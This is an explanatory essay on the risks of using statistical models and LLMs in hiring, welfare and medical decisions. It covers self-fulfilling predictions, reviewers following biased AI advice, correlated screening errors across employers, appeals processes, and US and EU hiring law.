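Nobody observes both risks for the same person, so an analyst has to compare similar people who did and did not take the course. This works only if the records capture whatever influenced both the caseworkers' choices and the outcome, the same condition that Zhang and Coston's remedy for decision dependency requires. Allocating some places at random avoids this requirement.

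### Predictions that change the outcome

If the employment office withholds training from the high-risk group in version A, 70 of the 100 people stay unemployed, just as the model predicted. The office may take this as proof that the model works and that nothing could have helped them. Zezulka and Genin call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and consider it particularly insidious because checking predictions against outcomes will never expose it.

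Their other example comes from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. A model learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A hospital that trusts the predicted 5% and sends these patients home will see four times as many deaths as it expected. This prediction is self-defeating, and someone would at least notice the mistake from the deaths. A conventional test on past patients would miss it because those patients also received intensive care.

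A prediction can also change the outcome when it leads to a penalty. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail for people with a high predicted risk of reoffending can make them more likely to reoffend.

One response is to adjust predictions until they come true after people have acted on them. Zezulka and Genin reject this because a pessimistic forecast that brings about the outcome it predicts would count as correct. Another is to choose whichever predictions lead to the best results, for example by overstating someone's risk so that a caseworker will help. Zezulka and Genin object that such a prediction already depends on a view about who deserves help, so people who disagree about that can't use it as evidence.

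An LLM that wasn't trained on the hospital's outcomes might avoid the mistake of treating asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, since medical texts describe it as a danger for them. But if a prompt asks how likely a patient is to die without stating the treatment, the model has to assume one. It would be better to ask separately about the risk at home and the risk in hospital. It is unclear whether LLMs can estimate the difference, because most studies of LLM triage have tested agreement with a nurse or a panel.

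### How reviewers respond to biased advice

The usual safeguard is a person who checks the recommendation before anyone acts on it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 online participants, who played recruiters for 16 occupations. They had four minutes per vacancy to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was unqualified. All the candidates were men, and other raters had judged the qualified candidates' work histories about equally good.

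Participants made their first choice without advice and the rest with simulated AI recommendations. In the moderately biased conditions, the recommendations favoured White candidates as often as three real language models had in a separate test, or favoured the other candidates to the same degree. In the severe conditions, they favoured one group every time. Wilson and colleagues excluded rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate or an error had given the AI recommendations the wrong balance between groups, which left 1,526 rounds. In each of these, the participant chose two qualified candidates from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated probability that White candidates were in the majority.

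| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Favoured White candidates about three times in four | 75% | 70% |
| Favoured White candidates every time | 90% | 85% |
| Favoured other candidates about three times in four | 25% | 23% |
| Favoured other candidates every time | 9% | 14% |

Participants reproduced the moderate biases almost exactly and resisted the severe ones only slightly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor followed them to some extent. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to increase choices against stereotype by about 13%, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

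Since the qualified candidates were equally good, participants lost nothing by following the advice. The experiment shows that biased advice can decide between similar candidates, but it doesn't show that people would choose a clearly worse candidate because of it. Similar candidates are common near a cut-off, though, so the influence of biased advice is a serious limitation of human review. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short for this reason. Professional recruiters with more time might do better than online participants.

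Medical studies show that people follow advice even when it is wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which incorrect LLM recommendations lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of training in using AI. Explanations can increase this tendency. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations that contained errors made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

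Other researchers have planted errors to see how many a reviewer finds. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts caught 44% of the planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and objected to 10% of its correct ratings. Noticing an error didn't always affect the experts' own ratings. They revised 21% of them after seeing a wrong AI rating and 17% after seeing a correct one.

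### Review that corrects errors

A study of debt cases in Los Angeles had better results. When someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment against them, but it is supposed to check first that the creditor has proved its case. Staff spend about four minutes on each request. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 default judgments and found that 4% had defects that should have stopped the court from issuing them.

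Researchers built an LLM tool that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the last payment was recent enough, and highlights the passages in the court files that support each answer. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 cases each, with or without the tool. Students without it judged 88% of the requirements correctly, while those with it judged 94% correctly and took a quarter less time. Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some on requirements that unaided students judged correctly.

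Most of the improvement came from the tool, which was right about 93% of the time on its own. Human review added roughly one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Still, the students did not lower the tool's accuracy, although the physicians' and recruiters' results might suggest they would.

The task probably helped, because a reader can check whether a highlighted date falls within the legal limit but can't find a line in a CV that proves one candidate is better than another. Worledge and colleagues also cite evidence that free-form explanations increase reliance on wrong answers, while explanations that people can check against a source can reduce it. An employer could have the LLM quote the part of the CV that meets each requirement, while the recruiter makes the overall judgment.

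To catch a model's mistakes, a reviewer also has to make different ones. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, in which the clinician is wrong in 95 and the model in 75. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about seven cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000). If both are wrong in 15, their errors overlap about twice as often as they would by chance, and review is less useful than we would expect from their accuracy alone.

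Showing either party the other's answer can create such overlap. Amoei and colleagues describe a later analysis of 58 cases from a trial. When the model answered after the clinician, it repeated all the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. They recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the model's. By the same logic, the model should answer without seeing the clinician's.

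A second model may be a weaker check than a person. In a study of 2,133 written cases that Amoei and colleagues cite, models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that errors overlapped even between LLMs and models built specifically to make decisions.

### One error at many employers

Overlapping errors matter even more to an applicant who applies to several employers. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of the qualified people who apply. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified person is 0.2 to the power of 10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use a screener with the same flaw, the chance is 20%, even though qualified applicants still get two wrongful rejections on average. Even if only a quarter of each screener's errors are shared,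 5% of qualified applicants are rejected by all ten employers.

An employer can't detect this by checking its own accuracy, which is the same in each case. Bommasani and colleagues could look for it because pymetrics screened applicants for many employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received "do not recommend" every time, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates were higher than independent decisions would have produced. But in the earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American firms, rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions.

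Repeated rejections often occurred because different models gave similar weight to the same stored gameplay, so one bad session could count against an applicant for 330 days. Shared models were seldom the cause, although 42 models did serve more than one employer. Applying more widely helps. When the researchers had 495 models score 939 applicants, at least 11% of the models recommended each applicant. But in a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The data don't show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes, since some people may have been poor candidates for every job they applied for.

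LLMs from different companies also tend to agree. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then compared some of the ratings with their own. They measured a model's error as the difference between its rating and the human one. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. More accurate models made more similar errors. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because if the researchers misjudged a CV, every model that judged it correctly would appear to make the same error.

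Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). About 20% got none when the employers used a variety of LLMs, and 75% would get none if they all used the same one. Using different models therefore leaves far fewer applicants without an interview than sharing one model, but still far more than independent judgments would.

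A shared model can benefit some applicants. In another simulation, each employer had one vacancy and each applicant could accept only one job, so the number of people hired was always the same. When all employers used one model, the favoured applicants received several offers and could pick the one they liked best, but employers were less likely to hire the candidates with the highest human ratings. Employers did best with the latest model from each company, because these models' greater accuracy outweighed the overlap in their errors.

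*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten more recent open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Each model repeatedly chose between two candidates' profiles for a vacancy, across 76 occupations. In 17.3% of cases, at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival over the same candidate. If a coin flip had decided each model's preference, this would have happened in about 1% of cases. The models' figure was 5.6% before post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions.

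Much of this agreement is desirable, because post-training made the models give more weight to whether a candidate's skills, job titles and degree matched the vacancy. But it also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Nine or more models decided against 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones with the same profiles. If most employers' models share this age bias, an older applicant will face it at most of the places she applies, rather than at a single employer.

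### What an appeal needs

People can sometimes escape a wrong decision by applying elsewhere, but a welfare claimant has only one government to apply to. In 2013 the Netherlands began using an algorithm to detect fraud in childcare benefits. According to Wang and colleagues, it wrongly accused 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions were based on incorrect data, and the parents had no way to get them corrected. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned. Officials added to the harm by demanding full repayment over small mistakes, but a working appeals process would have limited the harm from both the algorithm and these demands.

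*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that bureaucracies give reasons and hear appeals because officials are inconsistent and sometimes wrong, and that automation can remove these protections. A loan applicant can tell a bank employee that her credit file contains an error, but an online form may have no field for it. In one American home-care assessment, an assessor recorded no foot problems for a person whose feet had been amputated. The answer was correct, but the software could not take the amputation into account.

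LLMs could ease this part of the problem. A claimant can explain an unusual situation in her own words, and the model can account for it without a new form. The model's output can also show an applicant that it found no evidence of a licence, so she can point to the line it missed. Rerunning the case with the correction takes very little effort.

A model's explanation is less helpful to an applicant if the stated reasons aren't what decided the case. If she disproves one of those reasons, she may get the same decision with a new one, and a fluent explanation may persuade her not to appeal. Running the same model again is likely to repeat a systematic error, and a different result may only be noise, so a rerun isn't an independent review. An appeal therefore needs the documents and prompt behind the decision. It also needs a person who judges the case before seeing the model's answer and has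 the authority to overturn the decision.

### What the law requires employers to show

American law has long connected discrimination with validity. Under the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, regulators look for adverse impact, usually by checking whether one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If it is, the employer must justify the procedure, for example by showing that scores predict job performance or that the test closely represents the work. An employer whose tool selects all groups at similar rates generally doesn't have to justify it, even if it doesn't predict job performance.

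The result of the 80% test depends on how an auditor groups the applications. Across all pymetrics applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. They argue that positions should be analysed separately because the guidelines concern individual jobs.

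The future of this rule is uncertain. A 2025 executive order questioned the principle that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects alone, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the consequences for employment law were still unclear. Applicants can also sue vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a claim proceed in 2024 that a screening-software company had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge let applicants aged 40 and over pursue an age-discrimination claim together. The judge did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

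New York City's Local Law 144 bans automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias and the results are public, as *BiasLab* (2026) explains. The audit compares how different groups fare and does not test whether the people selected do the job better. Bommasani and colleagues say the law's effect has been limited because employers have discretion over whether it covers their tools. The city's guidance also lets vendors pool data from several employers, so an audit can miss differences like those that researchers found in the pymetrics data only when they looked at each position.

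The European Union's AI Act goes further by classing most systems for recruiting and assessing workers as high-risk. Their suppliers must manage risks, document the system's accuracy and make human oversight possible. People affected by certain decisions can also ask for an explanation of the system's role. But a supplier could report high accuracy at predicting recruiters' decisions without showing that the recruiters choose good workers. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for recruitment systems, to December 2027 at the latest, so employers and suppliers need to check which date applies.
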